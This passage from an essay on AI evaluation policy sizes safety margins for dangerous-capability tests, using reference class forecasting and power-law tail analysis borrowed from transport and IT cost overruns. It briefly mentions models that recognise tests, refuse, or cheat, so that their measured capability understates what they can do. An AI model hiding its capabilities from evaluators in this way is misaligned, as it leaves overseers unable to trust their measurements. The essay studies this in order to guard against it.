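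Bova and colleagues set the dangerous threshold at 5 on a 10-point scale and assumed that danger rises by one level per time step. They compared two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other (their results fit sensitivities of k = 2 and k = 0.5). The more sensitive tests detected the crossing after 0.5 steps on average. The less sensitive tests took 1.5 steps on average and had just under a 10% chance of missing it altogether.

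They then cut the sensitivity of both sets of tests to 0.1 above level 6, as if the evaluators had run out of resources for harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing was still only about 10% with the better tests, but it rose to 40% with the weaker ones. When they moved the threshold above level 6, even the better tests missed the crossing more than 80% of the time. A lower threshold gave the tests more chances to detect the crossing, as an alert threshold also does.

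The model leads to a simple formula for the margin. Suppose a system grows by G after its last test and then reaches the dangerous threshold. At the time of that test it was already B − G above the alert threshold, so with constant sensitivity the chance that the tests missed this is exp(−k(B − G)). To keep the chance below p, the developer needs

B > G + ln(1/p) / k.

With G = 1 level and p = 10%, the margin is about 2.2 levels if k = 2, and 5.6 if k = 0.5. Less growth reduces the first term and better tests reduce the second. (The second term is part of the elicitation gap, so a developer that already has an estimate of E shouldn't add it again.)

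In the model, competition makes both terms worse. Developers under pressure to release first spend less on new tests as their systems improve. Their early tests keep the bias small for a while, or even shrink it, but the bias rises sharply when the systems outgrow those tests near the threshold, so a good early record can be misleading. If competition also leads developers to test only after large steps in capability, they learn less about how danger grows and are more likely to be surprised.

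Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget for new tests between those near the current level of capability and those near the threshold. In the simulations, evaluators who tested only near the current level fell further behind over time, because they based each new guess on an estimate that was already too low. Those who tested only near the threshold could not see the trend towards it.

These examples use invented numbers, and Bova and colleagues say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They looked at evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, and concluded that the results could not be directly converted into a test sensitivity. The formula also assumes that errors shrink exponentially with distance, which may be far too optimistic if a single missed improvement can hide a very large gap.

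### Testing more often or widening the margin

With the nine-month exposure period and a four-month doubling time, expected growth is 2.25 doublings. Testing every three months instead of six cuts this to 1.5, and testing every month cuts it to 1.0. Even continuous testing would leave 0.75, because the developer would still need three months for analysis and safeguards. Preparing the safeguards in advance reduces expected growth by 0.5 doublings without extra tests, so it is usually the first thing to try.

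A shorter interval also limits the effect of misjudging the growth rate. If the rate unexpectedly doubles, capability grows by an extra 2.25 doublings over a nine-month exposure period, but by only 1.5 over a six-month one. A wider margin does not reduce this extra growth, and it restricts more harmless models. But frequent testing can make the tests worse, which is why Anthropic gave up its three-month schedule. If hurried tests understate capability by another doubling, that error is larger than the 0.75 doublings of unexpected growth that the shorter period avoids.

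More frequent testing does little about jumps in capability, because one training run can carry a model across the whole margin between two scheduled tests. A test before every release protects the public in that case, but it doesn't prevent theft or misuse inside the company during development. Checks during training that take little compute can help with this. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so an unexpected fall in loss could trigger an early full assessment. The developer would need a separate check during reinforcement learning, which can add a great deal of capability without changing the pretraining loss.

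I would shorten the interval between tests only until their quality begins to suffer. The margin then has to cover the growth that can still happen in that time, allowing for jumps and the chance that the trend has already changed.

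## Using the record of past errors to size a contingency

A developer that estimates E and G from its own tests and trends is still judging its own work. People who plan railways and bridges have the same problem, and some of them handle it with reference class forecasting. They look up how wrong earlier estimates were and use that record to set a contingency, a reserve large enough that the final cost has only a chosen probability of exceeding the estimate plus the reserve. This method is a concrete way to use what the EU code calls the historical accuracy of similar assessments.

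### From a school curriculum to a tram line

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that errors in planning are systematic. People, including experts, underestimate costs, time and risks, even when they know about this tendency. Kahneman later blamed the "inside view", in which planners work from the details of their own project and ignore the outcomes of similar projects, which are the starting point for the "outside view".

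In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) retells an example from Kahneman's career. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had done. About 40% had given up, and none of the others had finished in under seven years. The expert had known this but had still joined in the team's estimate. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

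Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, turned the idea into a procedure for Britain's Department for Transport in 2004. The consultants Ove Arup made the first recorded use of it that October, when they reviewed the plans for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added a 25% reserve, for a total of about £320 million. Using Flyvbjerg's figures, Arup calculated that the project needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance.

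### Reading off the uplift

Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, sets out the method, which comes down to four steps:

1. Choose a class of similar, finished projects. It must be broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Divide each project's actual cost by its estimate, after removing inflation, and put these overrun ratios in order.
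3. Choose an acceptable chance, p, of exceeding the budget.
4. Find the ratio q that a share 1 − p of the projects did not exceed. The budget is the estimate times q, and the uplift is q − 1.

Flyvbjerg's example is a metro line with an estimated cost of £300 million. The reference class has 46 rail projects, three of them British. Half had an overrun ratio of 1.40 or less, and 80% had 1.57 or less. The last row of the table uses the 90% uplift from the 2006 paper.

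| Chance of staying within budget | Uplift | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | £420 million |
| 80% | 57% | £471 million |
| 90% | 68% | £504 million |

(The 2004 guidance gives £504 million as the budget for 80%, evidently by mistake, since a 57% uplift on £300 million comes to £471 million.)

The 50% figure suits a funder with many projects, because savings on some can pay for overruns on others. A single project with no access to more money needs 80% or 90%. An AI developer is closer to the single project, because a model that turns out safer than measured can't make up for one that turns out more dangerous.

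In 2020 consultants recalculated the uplifts from much larger classes. The Department for Transport's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020) draws on 355 rail projects instead of 46. The 50% uplift for rail fell from 40% to 19%, but the 80% uplift rose slightly, from 57% to 60%. The same metro line would now get £357 million or £480 million. So the estimate of the typical error halved, while the figure that a cautious planner would use hardly moved. (The two sets are not quite comparable, because the newer one strips contingency out of the estimates and Flyvbjerg could not tell how much the older estimates contained.)

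The update also gives uplifts for earlier stages of planning. For rail, the 50% uplift is 19% at every stage, but the 80% uplift falls from 121% at the first outline to 60% at the final business case. If AI assessments behave similarly, a test of a half-trained model may have about the same typical error as a test before release, but a far larger error in the bad cases. The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks, because the 80% uplifts for roads, bridges and buildings change between stages by exactly the same number of percentage points as those for rail. This suggests that the consultants applied one adjustment to all of them.

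### How accurate the forecasts have been

The best test compares the budgets planners set using this method with the projects' final costs. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, did this for 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003 and completed before 2019. The average overrun was 5%, compared with 38% in an earlier Treasury study of 50 public projects. Planners had aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of the projects did so. Park also looked at 68 American projects whose planners had used computer simulations of the risks. Of these, 53% stayed within budget, though planners had aimed for a 70% chance of doing so.

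The fall from 38% to 5% probably exaggerates the benefit. Of Park's British projects, 35 were roads, while the Treasury's 50 covered many kinds of public work. In Flyvbjerg's data, the average overrun for roads was only about 20%. Park also left out cancelled projects and cost increases during early planning. The 62% is less surprising than it seems, because with 39 projects, chance alone would produce a result that high about one time in ten. The American shortfall is much harder to attribute to chance.

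Even with a nearly correct average, individual forecasts could be far off. The worst of the British projects cost 2.76 times its budget.

Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 studies and found the evidence for the method generally favourable, with exceptions. The method improved forecasts for 420 public buildings in Turkey. A study of 110 transport projects in Iceland found no urgent need for it, perhaps because forecasts there were already fairly accurate. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (2019) followed a Danish railway signalling programme where the method did not make the cost estimates accurate.

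The review's most relevant study for safety margins covers 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Higher cost forecasts would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some that were worth building, and the method did not improve the economic results overall. A wide safety margin has the same drawback, since it also restricts harmless models.

The British government has done surprisingly little direct checking. In 2021 it commissioned a review of the new uplifts, *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, in which De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues judged the analysis rigorous on the whole. But they asked for the forecasts made since 2004 to be compared with actual costs, and for the uplifts to be tested on projects that the consultants had not used to calculate them. They could not repeat the analysis because the data were confidential.

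### What the critics say

Planners' choice of class can change the uplift a good deal. Flyvbjerg's guidance puts guided buses on wheels with roads and guided buses on tracks with rail, so the 80% uplift is 32% for the first and 57% for the second. In the 2020 data, the 80% uplift for roads is 47% using projects worldwide and 37% using only British ones. A statistical test on typical overruns found no significant difference between the two groups, but tests on the whole distributions found one. Someone who wants a smaller reserve can therefore often find a respectable class that gives one. Flyvbjerg warns that this discretion lets optimism back in, so it is best to fix the class before anyone sees the uplift.

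The data are also selective. Flyvbjerg found cost records for 353 projects and rejected 85 as unreliable. Managers whose projects went badly have a reason to keep their figures private, so he concluded that the uplifts were probably too low. He declined to raise them by judgement, since that would reintroduce the subjectivity the method is meant to remove.

The fiercest dispute is about which baseline to measure overruns from. Flyvbjerg's group uses the budget at the decision to build. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, two construction researchers, would use the contract, which comes later and gives smaller overruns. Suppose a city approves a tram at £100 million, signs contracts for £130 million and ends up paying £140 million. The overrun is 40% from the budget and about 8% from the contract. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues reply in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018)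 that the contract is the right baseline for judging the builder, but is irrelevant to whether the people who approved the project had an accurate figure, which is what they want to know. Their reply seems right, and it applies directly to AI.

The two sides also disagree about causes. Flyvbjerg attributes overruns to optimism bias, which is honest self-deception, and to strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately give low figures to win approval. Quoted in TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui contrast this view with one that attributes overruns to changes in a project's scope. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, contend that the evidence for a planning fallacy comes from flawed methods. *The cost performance of transportation projects* reports that 47% of a set of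 Hong Kong projects deviated from their approved budgets, with errors in both directions. Flyvbjerg argues that errors caused by poor data or models should average out near zero and shrink as forecasting methods improve. He finds neither pattern in 70 years of cost data and takes this as evidence of bias.

The size of a contingency doesn't depend on which explanation of the past errors is right. A city has to pay for a tunnel's cost overrun whether the planners were dishonest, too optimistic or changed the route. The cause matters more for how long the record stays useful, because planners who underestimate on purpose can adjust their figures once they know about the uplift.

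Another major criticism is that people may change their behavior when they expect a standard uplift. Cantarelli and colleagues cite several warnings that sponsors may submit a lower estimate because they expect someone to raise it. Contractors may also spend a reserve because it is there. Flyvbjerg's remedy is to combine the uplift with tight contracts and rewards for controlling costs. In AI, evaluators who know that the developer will add a standard factor have less reason to work hard at elicitation. If they run weaker tests than those in the record, a factor based on that record will be too small. The developer should therefore set a minimum standard of effort for each class of assessments, and put those that fall short in a separate class with a larger factor.

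### Carrying the method over to AI

| Transport project | AI assessment |
|---|---|
| Estimate at the decision to build | Capability first assessed, when the developer decides on safeguards |
| Final cost | Capability later established |
| Final cost divided by estimate | Later capability divided by first |
| Constant prices | Same tasks, scoring and scale |
| Change of scope | Update to the model |
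| Uplift | Safety margin, expressed as a factor |

Let M and T be the measured level and the dangerous threshold on a scale where ratios make sense, such as task length in hours. If q is the ratio that a share 1 − p of past assessments did not exceed, the developer should act once

M × q ≥ T, or equivalently M ≥ T/q.

If the dangerous threshold is at 16-hour tasks and q is 4, the alert threshold is at 4-hour tasks. On a log scale, the margin B is the logarithm of q.

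The baseline should be the score that the developer relied on. Heron, the invented model, scored 85 in March, and in May an outsider got it to perform at a level equivalent to 105. Suppose the developer had noticed part of the problem in April and corrected the score to 97. The recorded error should still be 20 points, because the developer released Heron based on the March score. Measuring from the April score would reduce the error to 8 points and make the developer's record look better than it should.

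Model updates are the counterpart here to changes of scope. If the developer improves Heron in June, that doesn't make the March test wrong about the March model, but the margin still has to cover the gain. The record should list gains from the unchanged model under E and gains from updates under G. A factor derived only from unchanged models covers E but not G.

### What a register would contain

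To calculate q, a developer needs a register of past assessments. Each entry should record:

- the exact version of the model, and the date on which evaluators took their copy;
- the decision that relied on the result, and the date by which the developer had acted on the next assessment;
- the danger in question, the test and its version, the number of tasks and the scoring rule;
- the raw score, its uncertainty, and the dangerous threshold on the same scale;
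- the effort: token budget, number of attempts, software, tools, fine-tuning, and whether the model refused or seemed to recognise the test;
- the evaluators' own forecast of what a better attempt would achieve;
- every later result, with its date, its cost, who obtained it, what had changed, and whether the model was the same;
- every later attempt that brought no gain, or a note that nobody has tried.

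The raw score matters because later users may want to convert it to log-odds. The evaluators' forecast shows whether they can predict their own errors. If they can, a smaller margin might be enough. The final item distinguishes a model that ten teams failed to improve from one that nobody retested, since both would otherwise be recorded with a ratio of 1. The register should also include ratios below 1, which occur, for example, when evaluators discover that a model cheated.

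Public material could supply the record's first entries. Developers publish test results when they release models, METR publishes time horizons with confidence intervals, and ARC Prize has scores for the same models on standard and adapted software. The UK AI Security Institute's comparison of token budgets gives a ratio of 7 in task length. These examples are useful but make a poor sample, because few start from a score that a developer relied on for a safety decision, and the errors that attract attention tend to be large.

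The survey of post-training enhancements by Davidson and colleagues is a partial precedent for a register, but it catalogued methods. A register would track individual assessments and include failed attempts.

The companies hold the better records. Signatories to the EU code must keep details of their evaluations for ten years, so the data for a proper register should be accumulating. Much of it is too sensitive to publish, but the British Department for Transport offers a workable precedent. Its *TAG* workbook gives the public the curves for each class of project, while the data behind them stay confidential. A public body could do the same with AI assessments. It should also give independent reviewers access to the entries, to avoid the difficulty that De Reyck and colleagues ran into.

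### Where the analogy is weak

A model may never have a final capability the way a finished railway has a final cost, because the model's best result can rise for as long as people keep trying.

Treating recently assessed models as finished cases can badly distort the calculation. Suppose a register has 20 assessments. Twelve models showed no gain over a full year, four showed a gain, and four are only two months old and have shown none so far. If the developer counts the new models as finished, 80% of the ratios are 1 and the calculated margin at 80% confidence is zero. If the developer leaves them out, only 75% of the ratios are 1, and the factor at 80% confidence comes from the models that improved. A simple rule is to follow every model for the same length of time and compare only complete records. Medical statisticians have better methods, which they use for patients who are still alive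 when a trial ends.

The period should last at least as long as the developer will rely on the score. If a model stays on the developer's servers, an entry can close when the developer retires the model, since nobody can use capabilities discovered later. If someone has stolen the model or the developer has published it, the entry never closes.

In both fields, the people who make the estimates can gain from a low figure. A city is more likely to get funding for a tram that looks cheap, and a developer whose model scores low on a test of dangerous capabilities avoids expensive safeguards. (On general tests developers have the opposite incentive, since high scores attract customers.) Flyvbjerg doubts that the method does much good where low figures are deliberate, unless there are also penalties and independent checks. Kahneman told Park that the method should reduce deliberate bias too, if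 independent agencies check the figures. Park's results give Kahneman's view some support, because British transport projects compete for public money and their forecasts still improved.

The incentive is harder to control in AI than in construction. A building project's final cost becomes known when the bill arrives, but an AI developer can keep its ratios close to 1 by never retesting its old models. Someone other than the developer therefore has to choose which models to retest and when.

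The records will also be few at first, and they will go out of date quickly. Flyvbjerg could use railway projects from decades ago because forecasts had not become more accurate since. With AI, last year's ratios may already be too small, because newer models gain more from a large token budget. Entries may also share a mistake. If one developer tests 20 models with the same faulty software, the 20 entries in the register amount to little more than one independent piece of evidence.

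Flyvbjerg concedes that a suitable reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technology, and that the outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than any in the record. Planners of fusion power plants also struggle to find a reference class because no such plants have been finished. One study in the review by Cantarelli and colleagues suggests using other projects of similar novelty and complexity. An AI developer could similarly use assessments of other companies' models or of other dangers, though the comparison would be looser.

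In several studies in the review, forecasts improved when forecasters started from the reference class and adjusted for evidence about the specific project. A developer could take its starting distribution from the register and widen it if, for example, scores were still rising when the token budget ran out. It should be more careful about narrowing the distribution, because under Flyvbjerg's rule, planners may use a smaller uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate significantly better than the planners of the earlier projects. A developer would have to get that evidence from later attempts to improve on its own scores, and none will exist for a new testing method until outsiders have had time to try.

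## Testing whether project overruns are fat-tailed

For a planner who accepts only a 1% chance of failure, the size of the contingency depends on how fat the tail of past overruns is. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), the largest attempt to measure such a tail, concluded that IT cost overruns follow a power law. Its method also applies to AI assessments, though they may not show the same power law.

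The dataset covers 5,392 projects that finished between 2002 and 2014 and cost $56.5 billion in total. About half came from US government agencies, through freedom of information requests, and the rest from private firms. For 4,677 projects, the dataset has both the actual cost and the estimate from the final business case. That estimate usually included a contingency of no more than 15%.

The median project came in on budget, with an overrun ratio of 1.0, and only 1,870 projects (40%) cost more than planned. The mean ratio was 1.8 because a few ratios were very large. The largest was 280.4 in the private sector and 239.8 in the public sector. Those two projects account for about 40% of the data set's variance, so the standard deviation of 8.5 is a poor measure of how much the other 4,675 vary.

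### Fitting the tail

The study follows a procedure that Clauset and colleagues designed to replace an unreliable visual test. Researchers used to plot their data on logarithmic axes, where a power law is a straight line, and conclude that the data followed a power law if the points looked straight. Samples of 100 values from a lognormal or an exponential distribution also look roughly straight on those axes.

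The procedure begins by estimating the tail exponent α for a given starting point x0, using only the n values above it:

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ/x0).

Suppose five projects have ratios above 2, namely 2.4, 3, 4, 6 and 20. Dividing each by 2 and adding the logarithms gives 4.68, so α is 1 + 5/4.68, or 2.07. If the last project had a ratio of 200 instead of 20, α would fall to 1.72. The standard error is roughly (α − 1)/√n, or 0.48 here, which is large enough to make the estimate nearly useless. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 values. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues started the tail at a ratio of 1.0, so that it included every project over budget, they got an α of 3.2.

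The next step is to find where the tail starts. For each possible starting point x0, the program fits a power law to the values above it and measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and the fitted curve (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance), then picks the x0 with the smallest gap. The gap is large when x0 is too low, because ordinary projects don't follow the power law, and chance makes the match worse when x0 is too high and few values remain. For IT costs, the best starting point was a ratio of 2.0, which left 495 projects in the tail and gave an α of 2.3.

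Bootstrapping then estimates how much these results would vary from sample to sample. The program draws a new sample from the original data, with repeats allowed, and fits everything again. Over 5,000 rounds, α had a mean of 2.35 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The simple formula gives a standard error of only 0.06 because it treats x0 as known. In the bootstrap, x0 had a standard deviation of 1.22, so much of the uncertainty about α comes from uncertainty about where the tail begins.

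Anyone can fit a power law to any data, so the fourth step tests whether the fit is plausible. The program generates artificial data sets from the fitted power law and fits a new power law to each. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets that match their own fit worse than the real data match theirs. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. The IT data passed with p = 0.27, and with p = 0.18 on a second measure of the gap between data and fit, the Anderson–Darling statistic.

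Finally, the procedure compares the power law with an alternative. Flyvbjerg and colleagues chose the lognormal, which failed the test of fit (p = 0.03 and 0.02). A direct comparison of likelihoods clearly favored the power law (p < 0.001).

They also had data on working time and schedules for some of the projects.

| Overrun in | Projects | Tail starts at | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 4,677 | 2.00 | 2.3 |
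| Effort (working time) | 158 | 1.49 | 2.6 |
| Schedule | 962 | 1.08 | 3.3 |

Schedules have the thinnest tail of the three, and the only one with a finite variance. The effort figure is shaky because it comes from only 158 projects, even before the cutoff. For both effort and schedule, the paper reports only that p was above 0.05, which is a laxer standard than requiring p above 0.1.

### 495 projects out of how many?

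The 495 projects in the tail are 10.6% of all 4,677 projects. The paper says they are 26.5% of the observations, and *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023) explains that this percentage is based on only the 1,870 projects that went over budget.

A new IT project has a 10.6% chance of costing more than twice its estimate, while one already known to be over budget has a 26.5% chance. Both figures are correct, but someone setting a contingency before the project starts needs the first. Using the second would roughly double the reserve.

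### How far the tests support a power law

A p-value of 0.27 means the data are compatible with a power law, but it doesn't show that they follow one. Clauset and colleagues tried their procedure on 24 well-known data sets, including earthquakes, city populations and deaths in wars. Seventeen passed the test of fit, but the researchers found the case truly convincing for only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. In most of the others, the lognormal or another fat-tailed curve fit about as well. They say the lognormal and the power law are extremely difficult to tell apart without an enormous sample.

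This makes it surprising that the power law clearly beat the lognormal in the IT study. Oddly, the study tested the power law on projects above a ratio of 2.0, where it passed, but tested the lognormal on projects above 10.0, where it failed. The direct comparison used all projects above 1.0, where the best-fitting power law has an α of 3.2, not the 2.3 that the study reports as its result. So it did not compare the two distributions on the tail that matters.

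On logarithmic axes, a lognormal is a parabola that bends downwards, but if its spread is very large and its peak lies far to the left of the cutoff, the part above the cutoff is practically straight, like a power law. The best lognormal for a tail can therefore never fit noticeably worse than the best power law. If the power law fit decisively better, the comparison probably didn't use the best lognormal. The bootstrap results also suggest this, since the refitted lognormals had an average log-mean of −11.95, compared with 1.32 in the original fit.

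This makes little difference to the size of a contingency, because a lognormal stretched that far calls for almost the same reserves as a power law. An ordinary lognormal would call for much less. Among 4,677 projects, one with the same median as the IT data and the same 90th percentile (about 2.1) would predict less than one project with a ratio above 10. The fitted power law predicts about 60, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that the actual points lie above the fitted line in that region. There is therefore very good evidence that IT costs have a fat tail, though not that they follow an exact power law.

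### The moving cutoff

Data that follow a power law give the same α above any cutoff, apart from chance. In the IT data, the tail seems to get fatter further out, since α falls from 3.2 for ratios above 1.0 to 2.3 for ratios above 2.0, and is below 2 for cutoffs between 7.1 and 18.8.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude from this that the average cost overrun for IT projects does not exist, since a power law with α below 2 has no finite mean. The argument is weak because whether a mean exists depends on the far end of the tail, and they report that α is not below 2 for the cutoffs they tried above 18.8. There is also little data in the far tail. If the fitted law is roughly right, about 95 projects have ratios above 7.1 and fewer than 30 have ratios above 18.8, so the standard error on α is between 0.1 and 0.2. An estimate slightly below 2 is then hard to tell from one slightly above it.

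Statisticians have also criticised the automatic choice of cutoff. Drees, Janßen and colleagues (2018), in *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis*, tested it on artificial data that followed a power law from the lowest value upwards, so the right choice was to keep everything. The procedure discarded more than a quarter of the data about one time in four, and more than half about one time in twelve. This made the variance of the estimated α about 88% higher than necessary. A 95% confidence interval from the simple formula missed the true α more than 8% of the time. The IT study largely avoids this last problem by bootstrapping the cutoff along with α.

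Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 ways of choosing a cutoff and warn that analysts often ignore the uncertainty in that choice. They work with a more flexible curve, the generalised Pareto distribution. For a value X that exceeds a high cutoff u, it says that

P(X − u > y) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with α = 1 + 1/ξ, so an α of 2.3 corresponds to a ξ of 0.77. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if ξ is negative, there is a largest possible value. The analyst does not have to assume a fat tail in advance, because the data determine the sign of ξ.

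The generalised Pareto distribution can also give a steadier estimate of the size of a rare event, which a planner setting a contingency needs more than the exponent. Belzile and Davison applied several methods to summer rainfall in Padova, Italy, since 1878. With the generalised Pareto distribution, the estimate of ξ varied a good deal with the cutoff, but the estimate of the heaviest rainfall to expect in a century barely changed. With the Hill estimator, which is equivalent to the formula for α above, the rainfall estimate kept rising as they lowered the cutoff and included more data. It would therefore make sense to check any contingency with both methods.

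### Which projects are in the data

The highest ratio, 280.4, comes from a small workflow project that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. The estimate may not have been serious, but removing the project would raise α only from 2.30 to about 2.31. The formula for α uses logarithms, so a single extreme value has little influence in a sample of this size. The study also split the projects into three groups by budget and found no significant difference between the groups' tails (p = 0.86).

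Errors in the records would be more worrying. The smallest ratio is 0.0014, meaning a project finished for about one seven-hundredth of its estimated cost. That is hard to believe and suggests that some entries are wrong or cover only part of the work. The same kinds of mistakes could produce very large ratios, and a few dozen such errors would be enough to change the far tail.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked 367 firms for data, and 29 agreed. Some of those 29 were consultancies, so their data cover projects at 872 firms. The sample also leaves out cancelled projects, because organisations rarely record what those projects would have cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that leaving out cancelled projects and firms that didn't share data makes project performance look better than it is, since cancelled projects were usually in trouble, and firms that track and share their costs are probably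 better at managing projects.

That seems likely, but it wouldn't necessarily change α. If the missing projects' ratios were all twice as high but their tail had the same shape, α would stay at 2.3. A larger share of projects would exceed any given ratio, though, so the contingency would be too small even with the right exponent.

### Linked components as a cause

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the tail is fat because the parts of an IT system depend on one another. If one part goes wrong, the parts connected to it may need changes too, and then the parts connected to those. They compare this to a forest fire in which lightning strikes one clump of trees and the damage depends on how many others are close enough to catch fire. Physicists use the forest-fire model as an example of self-organised criticality, in which a system drifts into a state where a small event can set off a chain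 reaction of any size.

To test the idea, they simulated projects with 300 components, each costing one unit. About half the components had no effect on others, most of the rest could affect between one and five, and two hubs could affect 25 and 75 respectively. In each run, one random component went over budget by a random amount of up to 280 units. Every component connected to it then went over by the same amount, as did the components connected to those, and so on. After 5,000 runs, the best fit was a power law with an α of 2.5, close to the 2.3 in the real data.

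The simulation only weakly supports the theory. The fitted power law applied only above a ratio of 28.7, while the tail in the real data starts at 2.0. The paper accepts the fit with a p-value of 0.07, but Clauset and colleagues' threshold of 0.1 would reject it. In the bootstrap, α had a standard deviation of 2.0, so its match with the value from the real data could easily be luck.

The simulated overruns are also far too large. On average, 881 of the 5,000 projects (about 18%) fell in the tail, which means they cost around 29 times their budget or more. The law fitted to the real data puts that share at about 0.3%. The simulated share is so high because each component affects 1.5 others on average, and when that number is above 1, trouble tends to spread through much of the system, as an epidemic does. The model's upper limit of 280 units also comes from the largest overrun in the real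 data, so the model starts with the extreme values it is supposed to explain.

A fat tail can also arise without chain reactions, from a mixture of projects with very different degrees of uncertainty. To check for this, the study compared projects of different sizes, types, lengths and sources, and found no significant differences in their tails. This rules out the obvious mixtures, but not one based on something nobody recorded, such as how much care went into each estimate.

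### Other kinds of project

The same research group found a power law in the cost of the Olympics. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn (2020) report in *Regression to the Tail* that every Games since 1960 has gone over budget, by 172% on average. They coined the title phrase for the expectation that an overrun will eventually exceed the largest one so far. But only about 30 Summer and Winter Games had been held in that time, fewer than the 50 values that Clauset and colleagues recommend for estimating α.

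*Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty* (Little, 2006) studied 106 projects at Landmark Graphics, a software company in Houston. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues' summary, the projects took twice as long as estimated on average, the worst took nearly seven times as long, and the ratio of actual to estimated time followed a lognormal distribution rather than a normal one.

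Little's data don't really contradict a power law, though, because a sample of 106 projects is too small to tell the two shapes apart. If all 106 had followed the schedule law from the IT study, with an α of 3.3 above a ratio of 1.08, their average ratio would have been about 1.9, and the chance of a largest ratio of 6.7 or less would have been about one in five.

Small samples also tend to understate how bad the worst cases are. The largest ratio in a power-law sample grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/(α−1)). Under the IT cost law, it would typically be around 9 among 72 projects and around 240 among 4,677. One of the older studies that Flyvbjerg and colleagues review had 72 projects, too few to reveal the tail even if it was there. Its largest cost overrun was 526%, a ratio of about 6.3.

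Transport projects provide better evidence of thinner tails. For the 46 rail projects behind Flyvbjerg's first uplifts, halving the chance of exceeding the budget from 20% to 10% took only 7% more money. Under a power law with an α of 2.3, it would have taken 70% more. (Only four or five of the 46 projects lie beyond the 90th percentile, so a fat tail could still start further out.)

Swedish data point the same way, at least for late estimates. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) compares the final costs of all 276 national transport projects completed between 2004 and 2022 with the estimates at the final go-ahead. The average overrun was 4%, the median 1% and the standard deviation 22%. Eliasson did not fit a distribution, but these figures limit how heavy the tail can be. With a standard deviation that small, no project can have cost more than about five times its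 estimate, and at most about 14 projects (5%) can have doubled in cost, whereas more than 10% of the projects in the IT data did.

The Swedish cost increases had a longer tail earlier in the planning process. Between a project's first appearance in the national plan and the point where it was ready to start, costs rose by 20% or less for half the projects and by less than 50% for three quarters, but the average rise was almost 60% because a minority of projects had very large increases. So the same kind of project can have a long or short tail, depending on when the planners made the estimate.

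Eliasson attributes the long early tail to Sweden's reluctance to cancel projects, not to linked components. Sweden hardly ever cancels a project once it is in the plan, even if the cost soars. Managers therefore have little reason to look for savings, and landowners and local councils can demand expensive extras in return for their cooperation. If this is right, the size of the tail depends partly on whether anyone is willing to stop a project that is going wrong.

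### What the exponent does to the contingency

Let p0 be the share of projects in the tail, and p the acceptable chance of exceeding the budget. Solving the power-law formula for the required ratio x gives

x = x0·(p0/p)^(1/(α−1)).

Each tenfold cut in p therefore multiplies the required ratio by 10^(1/(α−1)). This factor is 2.7 when α is 3.3, 5.9 when α is 2.3, and exactly 10 when α is 2. Below 2, the required ratio grows faster than the risk shrinks.

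For IT costs, x0 is 2.0 and p0 is 10.6%, so a manager who accepts a 10% chance of running out of money needs a budget of 2.1 times the estimate. The table shows how the required budget grows from that point under different tails. The lognormal is the ordinary one, with a median of 1.0.

| Chance of exceeding the budget | Lognormal | α = 3.3 | α = 2.6 | α = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
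| 1% | 3.8 | 5.7 | 8.8 | 12.3 |
| 0.1% | 5.9 | 15 | 37 | 72 |

At 1% the fattest tail requires more than three times as much as the lognormal, and at 0.1% about twelve times as much.

Ordinary uncertainty about α also has a large effect at the extremes. The bootstrap standard deviation of α is 0.20. If the true value is 2.5 instead of the estimated 2.3, the required ratio at 0.1% falls from 72 to 45, and if it is 2.1, the ratio rises to about 137. For a planner who uses the best estimate of α, the shortfall if that estimate is too high is therefore larger than the excess if it is too low.

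## Judging whether errors in AI assessments are fat-tailed

Whether errors in AI assessments are fat-tailed depends partly on the unit used to measure them. Under the power law fitted to IT costs, a manager who accepts a 0.1% chance of failure needs a reserve of 72 times the estimate. That reserve is equivalent to 6.2 doublings of the estimate, which sounds far more manageable.

Taking logarithms turns a power law into an exponential tail. Let Y be the error in doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio X, and let y0 be the logarithm of the cutoff x0. Then for any y above y0

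P(Y > y) = p0·2^(−(α−1)(y−y0)).

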